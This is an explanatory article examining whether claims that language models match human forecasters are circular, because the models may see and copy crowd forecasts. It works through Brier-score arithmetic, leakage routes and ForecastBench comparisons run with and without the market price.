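# When AI Forecasters Can See Human Forecasts: Circularity in Claims That Language Models Match Human Forecasters

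## Forecasting platforms, human baselines and the claims of parity

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event, such as an election result or a rocket launch, by weighing evidence and precedent. People use it when there is too little data for a statistical model. Thousands of people make such forecasts on public websites, for money or enjoyment, and the websites combine their forecasts into a single number. In the last few years, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and several groups have reported that the models do about as well as the people. Here, a parity claim is a claim that an AI system forecasts as accurately as a stated human group. Its meaning depends a good deal on which humans are in that group and what information the model had when it answered.

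### How a platform arrives at one number

Metaculus, one of the main platforms, asks its users for probabilities directly. According to its FAQ, the published figure is the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more, so it responds faster to new forecasts than an unweighted figure would. In the FAQ's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the published figure is 60%. If the middle forecaster withdraws, it drops to 50%. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the weighting formula. A person's *t*-th forecast on a question gets weight e^√t, so a fourth forecast counts about 2.7 times as much as a first.

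Metaculus excludes bots from its combined forecast by default. It also hides that forecast for a while when a question first opens, because human forecasters, like AI ones, lean on a number they can see, and the earliest forecasts would otherwise influence later ones.

Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, whose forecasts come from trading. A share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely and sees shares at 0.50 expects to make 0.10 on each, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The price settles when traders on balance see no more profit in moving it, which is why people read it as a probability. Polymarket's documentation describes an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40, the site displays the midpoint, 37%. A new market on the site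 has no price until two traders agree, for example when one is willing to pay $0.60 for Yes and another $0.40 for No.

Manifold uses play money. According to its FAQ, any user can create a market on any question, and the same user normally decides how it resolves. Trades go first to other users' standing offers and then to an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price and adjusts it with each bet. In a market with little money in it, one large bet can move the probability a long way. A Manifold price may therefore reflect heavy trading on a national election or bets by a few hobbyists.

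Other sites combine forecasts differently. Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of forecasts, while INFER starts with a simple mean and later gives more weight to people with good track records. In what follows, "crowd forecast" means any of these combined numbers, including medians and prices.

Forecasting platforms appeal to AI researchers because they supply questions, outcomes and human forecasts in one place. Each question comes with a background note, a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. One of Halawi and colleagues' examples asks whether SpaceX's Starship will lift off before 1 May 2023, and counts as Yes only if the rocket leaves the pad intact and under its own power. The platform later records the outcome, and it also keeps a dated history of the crowd forecast. Halawi and colleagues gathered 48,754 questions and more than seven million individual forecasts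 from such platforms, though only 5,516 yes-or-no questions remained after filtering.

The crowd is also a fairly strong baseline. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users was consistently more accurate than the combined forecasts of only the best 5, 10 or 30.

### The Brier score

Most of the studies score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Researchers average the scores across questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, the usual benchmark for no skill.

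The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% receives 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecaster can avoid it. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore nearly useless for comparing forecasters. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the crowd scored 0.104 on Metaculus questions and 0.200 on Manifold questions. Manifold's users may be worse forecasters, or its questions may be harder, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

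Timing also matters, since a forecast made the day before an election has an advantage over one made a month earlier. A fair comparison needs forecasts on the same questions, made on the same days. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, for instance, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) generally recorded the human median at the end of the day on which they queried each model.

The margins at stake are small. Halawi and colleagues call a gap of 0.02 large, and some parity claims turn on a few thousandths.

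### Which humans?

"Human-level" can mean at least five things. The lowest standard, which few people now argue about, is the public median, the middle forecast from a sample of ordinary people. In a review of the evidence up to May 2026, Metaculus (2026) reports that the public median once ranked second on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public leaderboard, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

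The next baselines are the platform crowd and the market price. The people behind them choose their own questions and mostly enjoy forecasting, so they are far from a random sample. Pooling their forecasts also cancels many individual errors, so the combined forecast can be much harder to beat than a typical member's.

Superforecasters are people selected for outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of a group of them as a human baseline, which combines selection with pooling. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought this unfair because it compares a single model with a crowd. The objection has some merit if the question is whether a model could replace one expert, but less if the question is whether the model is as good as the best forecast a client could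 buy.

The fifth baseline is a professional panel. Metaculus hand-picks a roster of Pro Forecasters, according to its *FutureEval* (2026), and they answer a subset of the questions in its bot tournaments. For yes-or-no questions, it compares the Pro team's median forecast with that of a team of top bots, so both sides benefit from pooling.

The choice of human baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best ostensibly beat the crowd but clearly lost to a group of experts.

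### Backtests and live tests

A language model's developer states a knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training text is supposed to end. Researchers can then backtest the model by taking questions that opened after the cutoff and have since resolved, and asking it to forecast as though it were still some past date.

Models forecast poorly without news from after their training cutoff, so most systems add retrieval, in which software searches for documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. In Halawi and colleagues' system, one model wrote search queries, and news services returned articles published before a chosen date. Another model discarded the irrelevant articles and summarised the rest, and the forecasting models read the 15 most relevant summaries. The researchers repeated this at up to five dates per question, spaced closer together near the start. For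 a question open for 70 days, their formula gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69.

Backtests are quick because the answers already exist, but a trace of the answer can reach the model. This is called outcome leakage, and it can be easy to miss. Halawi and colleagues point out that they could not space their five dates between a question's opening and its resolution. A question of the form "will this happen by June?" resolves early only if the event happens, so the dates themselves would have hinted at Yes. They also tested their two main models on 20 events from the months after the test questions began, and neither showed knowledge of any of them.

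In a live test, models make their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Schoenegger and colleagues queried their models within 48 hours of each question opening, then waited for the questions to resolve. This design rules out outcome leakage, but the wait can last months, and the number of questions tends to be small.

### The claims

Four papers from 2024 started the argument, using models that are now long out of date. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of 12 models on 31 live Metaculus questions was statistically indistinguishable from the human median in a tournament with 925 participants. Halawi and colleagues backtested their system on 914 questions from five platforms, where it scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, which they described as nearing the crowd. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) reported that a set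 of models that could search the web and run code scored 0.169 on 201 questions, against 0.172 for Manifold prices. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest claim, announcing a "superhuman" bot based on a backtest against the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions.

Writers at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems and so had a stake in the matter, disputed all four that September. Schoenegger and colleagues' preprint had counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. By comparison, the crowd in Halawi and colleagues' data scored 0.101 better than a constant forecast of 50%. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd by 0.03, though they elsewhere called a difference of 0.02 large. The FutureSearch writers suspected that many of the Manifold markets Hsieh and colleagues used were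 thinly traded. They also objected that the models had been run after the date of the market prices, with only Google's unreliable date filter to keep out newer information.

The "superhuman" result held up least well. According to *AI forecasting bots incoming*, Danny Halawi reran the published code on 324 newer questions, and the bot scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141 (lower is better). He also found that the underlying model had information about who became Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023, after its supposed cutoff, and that the Metaculus dataset included a question on this. According to Metaculus, the bot narrowly beat the crowd on the original 177 questions, 0.0934 to 0.0952, only after a statistical recalibration that was not applied to the crowd. Without it, the bot scored 0.0999.

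These objections were mostly right, and live evidence at the time supported them: the Pro team beat the bot team in each of four Metaculus contests between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. But the models kept improving. In May 2026, Metaculus still warned readers to distrust claims of superforecaster parity because they rested on backtests, but it also relayed a projection that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around November.

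In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Metaculus reported that ten Pros narrowly beat a team of top bots in its January to April 2026 tournament, but the difference was not statistically significant.

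Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also mentions that he has been working with an AI forecasting company, and explains that by "parity" he means statistically indistinguishable, which is a weaker claim than equal. A test with few or noisy questions can fail to distinguish two forecasters of quite different ability, and 31 questions is very few.

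The arguments in 2024 were largely about statistics and whether the models had already seen the outcomes. Live tests remove the second concern and larger live tests reduce the first, but neither stops a model from seeing the crowd forecast, which most platforms publish on the same page as the question. Manifold's FAQ presents its public probabilities as a benefit because anyone can use them, which presumably includes a language model with a search engine. It is therefore unclear whether the systems that matched human forecasters made their own forecasts or read the humans' forecasts.

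## The circularity argument, step by step

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduced the term "piggybacking" for the worry that AI forecasters may only be repeating human forecasts. Most of the paper covers other faults, with only a few paragraphs on piggybacking.

The platforms that supply the questions also publish crowd forecasts, often for months before anyone knows the answer. A language model may therefore see the crowd forecast before making its own. If it then scores as well as the crowd, it may have done so by repeating the crowd's forecast. In that case the comparison would be circular, because it would compare the crowd's forecasts with themselves.

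A model that saw the crowd forecast might have arrived at the same number without it. The conclusion is only that we can't tell from equal scores whether it would have.

Paleka and colleagues warn that piggybacking can affect what ForecastBench scores mean. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which a forecast on a platform question got a provisional score before the question resolved. This score was the squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, on the reasoning that crowds tend to move towards the truth. Under that rule, copying the crowd is close to the best possible strategy. Suppose a model sees a crowd forecast of 48% and submits it, and the crowd forecast later moves to 52%. The model's penalty is 0.0016. A model that submits 20% has a penalty of 0.1024 until the question resolves, even if its reasons are excellent and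 the event proves it right.

### Three ways in

The simplest way for human forecasts to reach a model is through the prompt. ForecastBench's question files include a freeze value, which for platform questions is the crowd forecast on the day the organisers built the set. For a question on whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035, the freeze value is 0.48, labelled as the community prediction. Three of the seven set-ups that Karger and colleagues ran included this number in the prompt. They also expected entrants to look up prices. If a model left a platform question blank, they filled in the crowd forecast, so that nobody would gain an advantage by scraping the websites. This is a sensible way to be fair between models, but it gives every entrant the human forecasts.

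The second route is retrieval. A model that searches for news about a question may find the platform's own page or an article that quotes the odds. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. Before showing the results to any model, it hid those that contained the question's own price, because a model could copy it. This filter removed 6.5% of results. For a question about a sports match, it might have missed a bookmaker's odds, which would help a model nearly as much as the price.

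The third is training data. If a question opened before the model's knowledge cutoff, the training text may include early crowd forecasts, even if the question resolved much later. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people had been betting and explaining their bets since May 2023.

Developers can also train a model to resemble the crowd without showing it any forecast from the test. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a model (gave it extra training) on its own best answers to older questions. They kept only answers that had scored better than the crowd and were within 15 percentage points of the crowd forecast. They then averaged each of these answers with the crowd forecast and trained the model to produce the result. They did this to avoid overconfidence. Such training would make a model's forecasts look more like a crowd's,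 though it isn't human forecast leakage in the strict sense, because the crowd forecasts belonged to other questions.

### Future questions cure a different fault

Human forecast leakage is easily confused with outcome leakage, where the answer itself reaches the model. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The set contained only questions resolved by January 2024, so this one could be included only if the answer was yes. They found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had this problem.

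Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model outcome leakage as a pull towards the answer. If *h* is the honest forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0), the leaked forecast is

(1 − w)h + wy,

where *w* runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model simply knows the answer). The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)². A model with *w* at one half keeps only a quarter of its honest Brier score, and so gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright.

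Human forecast leakage moves the model's forecast towards the crowd's. At full strength, it gives the model the crowd's score, whereas outcome leakage gives it a score of zero. Outcome leakage can therefore make a model score far better than any human. Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after the questions had settled, using the search services' date filters to exclude later pages. With one service's filtered results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 on 60 questions. The market had scored 0.176 on the full set, and copying its price would not have produced 0.080.

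A suspiciously good score is a reason to look for outcome leakage. But copying the crowd's forecasts produces a score close to the crowd's, as real human-level skill would, so the score gives no reason to suspect copying.

Live tests prevent outcome leakage by using only questions about the future, but they don't stop the model from seeing the crowd forecast, which exists as soon as a few people have made predictions and is easiest to find while the question is open. A live test may even make the problem worse, because a system with a search engine can search the whole web, including that morning's prediction market prices, whereas researchers running a backtest can restrict the model to an archive of old news articles.

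Published descriptions of live tests tend to omit this. Karger and colleagues write that asking about the future "eliminates concerns of contamination", though their paper includes crowd forecasts in some of the prompts. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench results, says there is "no risk of training contamination". Both statements are correct about outcomes, but they would be wrong if read as covering human forecasts too.

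In a backtest, the two faults can also occur together. If the model retrieves a market price from after its supposed forecast date, and that price has jumped to 99% because the event has just happened, the price contains both the human forecast and the answer.

### What copying does to the score

Let *m* be the crowd forecast on a question, *f* the forecast the system would make without seeing *m*, and *y* the outcome. The crowd's error is m − y and the system's is f − y, and their Brier scores are B_m and B_f.

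A system that submits *m* unchanged scores exactly B_m, however bad it is at forecasting. Suppose it instead adds a random deviation to each copied number, with an average of zero and a variance of s², unrelated to the crowd's errors. Its expected score is then

B_m + s².

Deviations of around five percentage points (s = 0.05) add only 0.0025 to the score. The model could therefore disagree with the crowd by several points on nearly every question, which might look like independent thought, and its score would barely change. The 0.081 margin for "equivalent" forecasters in Schoenegger and colleagues' preprint leaves room for random deviations of about 28 points.

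A system is more likely to do some thinking of its own and then lean on the crowd. If it gives weight *w* to the crowd forecast and 1 − w to its own, it submits wm + (1 − w)f. Its error is the same weighted average of the two errors, and squaring gives an expected score of

w²B_m + (1 − w)²B_f + 2w(1 − w)C.

Here *C* is the average of (m − y)(f − y), the product of the two errors. On a yes-or-no question both errors have the same sign, so *C* is never negative. It is large when the crowd and the system make large errors on the same questions.

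Take a crowd that scores 0.10 and a system that would score 0.15 by itself, with C = 0.09. If the system gives the crowd a weight of 0.8, its score is

0.64 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.15 + 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0988.

The system is a much weaker forecaster than the crowd, since a gap of 0.05 is very large in this field. After moving its forecast four-fifths of the way to the crowd's, the system scores 0.0012 better than the crowd.

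To see when this can happen, write *v* for the weight on the system's own forecast, so v = 1 − w, and subtract B_m from the blended score. The difference is

v²(B_m + B_f − 2C) − 2v(B_m − C).

The first bracket equals the average squared gap between *m* and *f*, so it can't be negative. A blend can beat the crowd only if *C* is less than B_m, in which case the second term outweighs the first for small enough *v*. In the example, the best value of *v* is about 14%, which gives a score of 0.0986, and any positive weight below about 28% beats the crowd.

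The condition depends on B_m − C, not on the system's own score, B_f. B_m − C equals the average of (m − y)(m − f), which is positive when the system tends to be below the crowd where the crowd was too high, and above it where the crowd was too low. A poor forecaster can meet the condition if it has a little information the crowd missed, or even if it has no information about the events. For example, if a crowd is overconfident, a program that answers 50% to every question will meet the condition, because pulling all the crowd's forecasts towards the middle improves them.

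If the crowd is well calibrated and already has all the system's information, the system's disagreements with it are just noise, and *C* equals B_m. The blend then scores worse than the crowd by v²(B_f − B_m). With 80% of the weight on the crowd, *v* is 0.2, so the blend's gap to the crowd is 1/25 of the system's original gap.

| Weight on the crowd forecast | Score if C = 0.09 | Score if C = 0.10 |
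|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1500 | 0.1500 |
| 50% | 0.1075 | 0.1125 |
| 80% | 0.0988 | 0.1020 |
| 90% | 0.0987 | 0.1005 |
| 100% | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

The right-hand column is probably more troubling for parity claims. The system there adds no information to the crowd's forecast, and by itself it is clearly worse than the crowd. But when it can see the crowd's forecast, the difference shrinks to 0.002, which is too small for most tests to detect.

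Two studies openly blended model and human forecasts, so *C* can be calculated from their results. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, while a blend with four times as much weight on the crowd scored 0.146. That implies a *C* of about 0.136, which is below the crowd's score, so adding the system's forecasts improved on the crowd's alone. They also tested GPT-4 without news articles, and it scored 0.206 alone and 0.150 when blended. Anyone who compared only the blended score with the crowd's 0.149 would have concluded that a model with no access to the news was as good as the crowd.

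Tao and colleagues' results were the opposite. Just before their questions closed, the average forecast of four 2026 models scored 0.219, against the market's 0.176. A blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179. This gives a *C* of about 0.18, slightly above the market's score, so no blend would have helped. Over all the dates on which the models forecast, *C* is about 0.199, the same as the market's score for those dates, which is almost exactly what we would expect from a forecaster with nothing to add. But the test had only 144 scored questions, and these four models had never seen the market price.

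### Accuracy, skill and added information

"The AI matches human forecasters" can mean three things. The first is that the system's forecasts are accurate. The second is that the system has independent skill, so it would be about as accurate if it had never seen a human forecast. The third is that the system adds information, so someone who already had the crowd forecast would do better by also using the system's forecast.

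Leakage doesn't undermine the first claim, because a copied 70% is exactly as accurate as the original, though anyone could read the original on the platform for free. Nor does it undermine the claim about added information, provided the test measures improvement on the crowd forecast, because a system that only copies the crowd shows no improvement. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a system's edge over the crowd, and say researchers could then openly give the system past market data.

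Leakage undermines the claim that the system has independent skill. In the worked example, the system's output is accurate (0.0988) and adds a little information, but the system still scores 0.15 without the crowd forecast. The difference matters most to people whose questions have no crowd forecast. A company that wants to know whether its supplier will deliver by March won't find a Metaculus page on it, so the system's score goes back to 0.15.

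A system can also have independent skill without improving on the crowd's forecasts. If it used the same news as the traders and reached the same probabilities without seeing the market price, it would be as accurate as the market but of no use to anyone who already had that price. Failing to improve on the crowd is therefore weak evidence of copying.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that all eight models did worse than the market without retrieval on 54 questions linked to Polymarket, and that the gap closed only when they could search. The paper's explanation is that searching let the models gather the same public information as the traders. That is plausible and, if true, would be real skill. But the gap could also have closed because the models came across the market price while searching, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which happened.

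### But people see the crowd too

Human forecasters also look at the crowd forecast before making their own. If seeing that forecast disqualifies the models, it seems it should disqualify the humans too.

Paleka and colleagues raise the objection themselves and reply that human forecasters have an incentive to beat the crowd on average. This is a good answer for prediction markets, where traders can expect a profit only when they disagree with the price, but a language model in a benchmark gets full credit for agreeing with the crowd.

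The reply is less convincing for other human baselines. Karger and colleagues guaranteed each of ForecastBench's superforecasters $1,000 and paid bonuses for individual accuracy. Unlike a trading profit, an accuracy bonus rewards a forecaster for staying close to a good price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, found that the human question set included the price for all 90 platform questions and that the superforecasters' written explanations referred to it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

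The superforecasters do seem to have done more than copy the market price. Dominus calculated that on the 57 of those questions that had since resolved, their median forecast scored 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. The market score used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the question set. An advantage this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.017), but Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and the result isn't significant after correcting for that many tests. Nobody knows what the superforecasters would have scored without seeing the price.

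Wanting to beat the crowd can also make forecasts worse, as Paleka and colleagues show elsewhere in the same paper. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose his answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. They also give a toy example in which a hidden fair coin determines whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%. A rival who always forecasts two-thirds will probably beat the honest forecaster if the series favours heads, and one who always forecasts one-third will probably do so if it favours tails. The honest forecaster has the best score on average but almost never comes first. A prize for first place therefore encourages people to move away from the crowd even if they know nothing the crowd doesn't.

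Incentives also don't change the arithmetic of blending. Karger and colleagues wanted humans and models to face "the same information environment", and giving both the price is fair in that sense. But it turns the test into a comparison of how well each side improves on the price. If both rely mostly on the price, both will score close to it, and a large difference in independent skill may produce a difference in scores too small to measure. Finding no significant difference would then be much weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems.

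### How much the argument proves

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not have proof" that the problems they list would lower the published performance claims. They argue that the models could have taken shortcuts, possibly without anyone intending it, and that this possibility makes the results hard to trust. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Forecasting is More Difficult than Other LLM Evaluations*, made a slightly stronger claim in its abstract, that such flaws "can lead to overly optimistic assessments".

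The evidence for piggybacking is also thinner than for some of the other faults. The paper includes a count of the questions that gave away their own answers, but no such count for human forecasts. Its evidence is the Manifold question and the remark about ForecastBench, and neither shows a model copying anything.

How much to discount a parity claim depends on how often the model saw the crowd forecast and how much weight it gave that forecast. Researchers can measure both. In a simulated trading exercise, Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market, so the weight *w* was roughly 0.5 in that exercise. Its shortfall against the market fell from 0.028 to 0.010.

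## The same models with and without the market price

ForecastBench comes closest to a controlled experiment on human forecast leakage. Its organisers ask the same models the same questions with and without the crowd forecast in the prompt, so any difference in accuracy should come from the crowd forecast.

### How ForecastBench is built

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates dataset questions from public data series, using templates. One example is whether the average temperature at the Abbeville weather station in France will be higher on some future date than on the day forecasts are due. Nobody trades on that question, so there is no crowd forecast to copy.

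The organisers average the scores on each kind of question separately and give the two averages equal weight, so half of a system's overall score comes from questions that have a crowd forecast. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that some market questions, such as those about commodity prices or casualty counts, look much like dataset questions.

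The freeze value of a market question is the crowd forecast about ten days before forecasts are due. Dataset questions also have freeze values. For the Abbeville question, it was the latest temperature, 17.95°C, which is useful background but not a forecast.

In the first round, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues tested 17 models, all now long out of date. In one prompt, they asked directly for a probability. In another, the "scratchpad" prompt, they told the model to list reasons for No and for Yes, settle on a first estimate and check it for overconfidence before answering. They added summaries of news articles, the crowd forecast, or both to some versions. They also set the models' randomness to zero, which makes it less likely that two runs differed by luck.

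### What the price was worth in 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. With the scratchpad prompt and no extra information, it had an overall Brier score of 0.136 on the 200 questions that humans also answered. With news it scored 0.139, and with the crowd forecast 0.122. The median forecast of 500 members of the public recruited online scored 0.121, and the superforecaster median scored 0.096. Claude therefore matched the public only when it had the crowd forecast.

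Including the crowd forecast in the prompt improved Claude's score on market questions by 0.026, more than the 0.015 gap between the public and the superforecasters on those questions. Claude's score on dataset questions was 0.138 with or without the crowd forecast, so its overall score improved by only 0.014, a little more than half of the 0.025 overall gap between the two human groups.

These are the scores of four models on the market questions, all with the scratchpad prompt (lower is better):

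| Model | No extra information | News | Crowd forecast | News and crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.130 |

On the same questions, the public median scored 0.089 and the superforecaster median scored 0.074, so none of the four models matched either group, even when given the crowd forecast.

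As the news columns show, news articles made all four models slightly worse, and the crowd forecast improved all four when they already had the news. These results count against the explanation that the market price helped only by bringing the models up to date on recent events, which they couldn't know about without search. If that were the reason, the articles should have helped too, and the price should have added little once the models had them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the 2024 search system may have found poor articles and a better one might have closed more of the gap.

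Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it received the crowd forecast without news, but this is probably noise because the comparison with humans included only 76 market questions. Karger and colleagues also ran the models on a larger set of 1,000 questions, half of which asked about pairs of events. On the market questions in that set, the crowd forecast improved Gemini's score from 0.128 to 0.106 and Claude's from 0.120 to 0.078. Claude's overall score improved from 0.144 to 0.123. That improvement is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), though the test assumes the questions are independent and many of them overlapped.

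The provisional scoring rule is a more serious problem because it rewarded copying the market price on questions that hadn't yet resolved. Even by August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions in the human set had resolved, so the rule must have affected the published scores a good deal.

Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, avoided this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) by using only resolved questions. It compared 46 pairs of set-ups from the July 2024 round, covering 17 base models. The set-ups in each pair differed only in whether the prompt included the price. With the price, all 17 models made forecasts closer to it, by a median of 7.7 percentage points, and had better Brier scores, by a median of 0.033. Provisional scoring therefore can't explain the improvement.

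### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench began reporting its results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100,

where *B* is the average Brier score after an adjustment for difficulty. Higher is now better. Perfect foresight gets 100, and always saying 50% gets 50, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A forecaster who was always certain and always wrong would get 0.

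A forecaster would get an index of 70 by giving a 70% chance to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't. It does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an index of 51.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because entrants answer different questions, some much easier than others. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it takes the forecaster's squared error on each question and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It averages these differences and adds back the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions. For example, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's on their resolved questions. In August 2026 the market's average over the pool was 0.0769, so their adjusted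 score was 0.0596 and their index was 75.6.

Because of the square root, the same improvement in Brier score raises the index more when the score is already low. Going from 0.25 to 0.24 adds about one point, while going from 0.09 to 0.08 adds about 1.7.

The square root also lets forecasters raise their expected index by misreporting their beliefs, which doesn't work with the Brier score. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected index of 58 if they report 70% (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30) and 70 if they report 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that honest reporting would still give the best expected index, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake after a reader questioned it. The leaderboard's order is the same as it would be under the average Brier score, because a lower average Brier score always produces a higher index.

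### The larger comparison

The biggest with-and-without comparison is Dominus's reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data from August 2026. It covers 30 runs of the organisers' own models and 2,916 matched pairs, where each pair is the same question with and without the price. The price improved 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 index points. The median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. (Those medians differ by more than 15.66 because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians.)

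The question is the same within each pair, so the difficulty adjustment cancels out and can't explain the gain. Without the market price, the models did barely better than a program that always says 50%. They did respectably when given the price, but they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. An index of 51.5 corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.235, and 68.1 to about 0.102. The difference is 0.13, around four times the median gain that Vaticinus Research found in the July 2024 round. The two analyses cover different models and questions, which may explain much of the gap. For instance, a model tested long after its knowledge cutoff has less to go on and would gain more from a recent price. It would be unwise to treat 16 points as the typical gain for language models, but it's hard to find a reading of the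 data in which the price helps only a little.

### Slower progress where the price was given

Since 2025, ForecastBench has had two main leaderboards. Models on the Baseline board get no tools, extra training or market price. Entrants on the Tournament board get the price and can use any method. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best models' scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on the Baseline board but only 0.015 on the Tournament board.

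The board that gives models the market price shows less progress than the one that doesn't. The institute attributes this to several models, most obviously GPT-4.5, mostly repeating the price. If an old model and a new one both do that, they get nearly the same score however much the new one has improved. Scores also end up close together when models blend the price with their own forecasts, because the shared price makes their final forecasts more alike.

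So access to human forecasts can make weak models look better than they are, and it can also hide progress. If scores on the Tournament board stayed flat, that would be poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at forecasting.

The two rates are weaker evidence than the matched pairs, though. Each describes the best models on its own board, which may not be the same models, and Dominus found that the boards adjust market questions for difficulty in different ways. Models without the price also start further behind and have more room to improve. On dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast, the institute estimated progress at 0.020 a year.

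### What the comparison leaves open

The paired runs show that ForecastBench's own models rely heavily on the price when the prompt contains it. But the organisers ran these models with simple prompts, while the 2026 parity claims are about more elaborate systems built by outside teams. Dominus notes that outside entries have no paired runs and that their makers don't publish their prompts.

Some of these systems do use the price. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares a new search agent with three entries that led the leaderboard in April 2026, from Cassi AI, xAI and Lightning Rod Labs. All three included the crowd forecast in their prompts for market questions. Cassi and xAI are also two of the three developers whose systems the Forecasting Research Institute named in its parity announcement in July, though Cassi had refined its system since the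 start of the year. Murphy's agent also receives the price, which Murphy reports "substantially improves" its score on market questions, even though it can also search.

Search probably does reduce the gain from seeing the market price. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, models without retrieval were between 1.8 and 10.8 index points behind the market, and searching closed the gap. A search agent denied the price might therefore lose much less than the 16 points in Dominus's comparison. But removing the price from the agent's prompt doesn't stop the agent from finding it. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that more capable models could look up prediction markets without being told to, and that this would blur the line between its two boards. A test that compares an agent with and without the price would also need to block the price in the search results.

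Even for models that can't search, "without the price" means only that the price isn't in the prompt. The training data may include an early crowd forecast, and in the 2024 runs with news, an article may have mentioned the odds. Leaks like these would improve the score in the "without" condition and shrink the measured gain from adding the price, so the experiment could underestimate how much the models' accuracy depends on human forecasts.

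### The humans had the price too

Comparing the models' scores without the price to the superforecasters' score would be unfair to the models, because the superforecasters' question set included the price. In one of the explanations that Dominus found, a superforecaster described moving towards a crowd consensus that was more confident than their own view.

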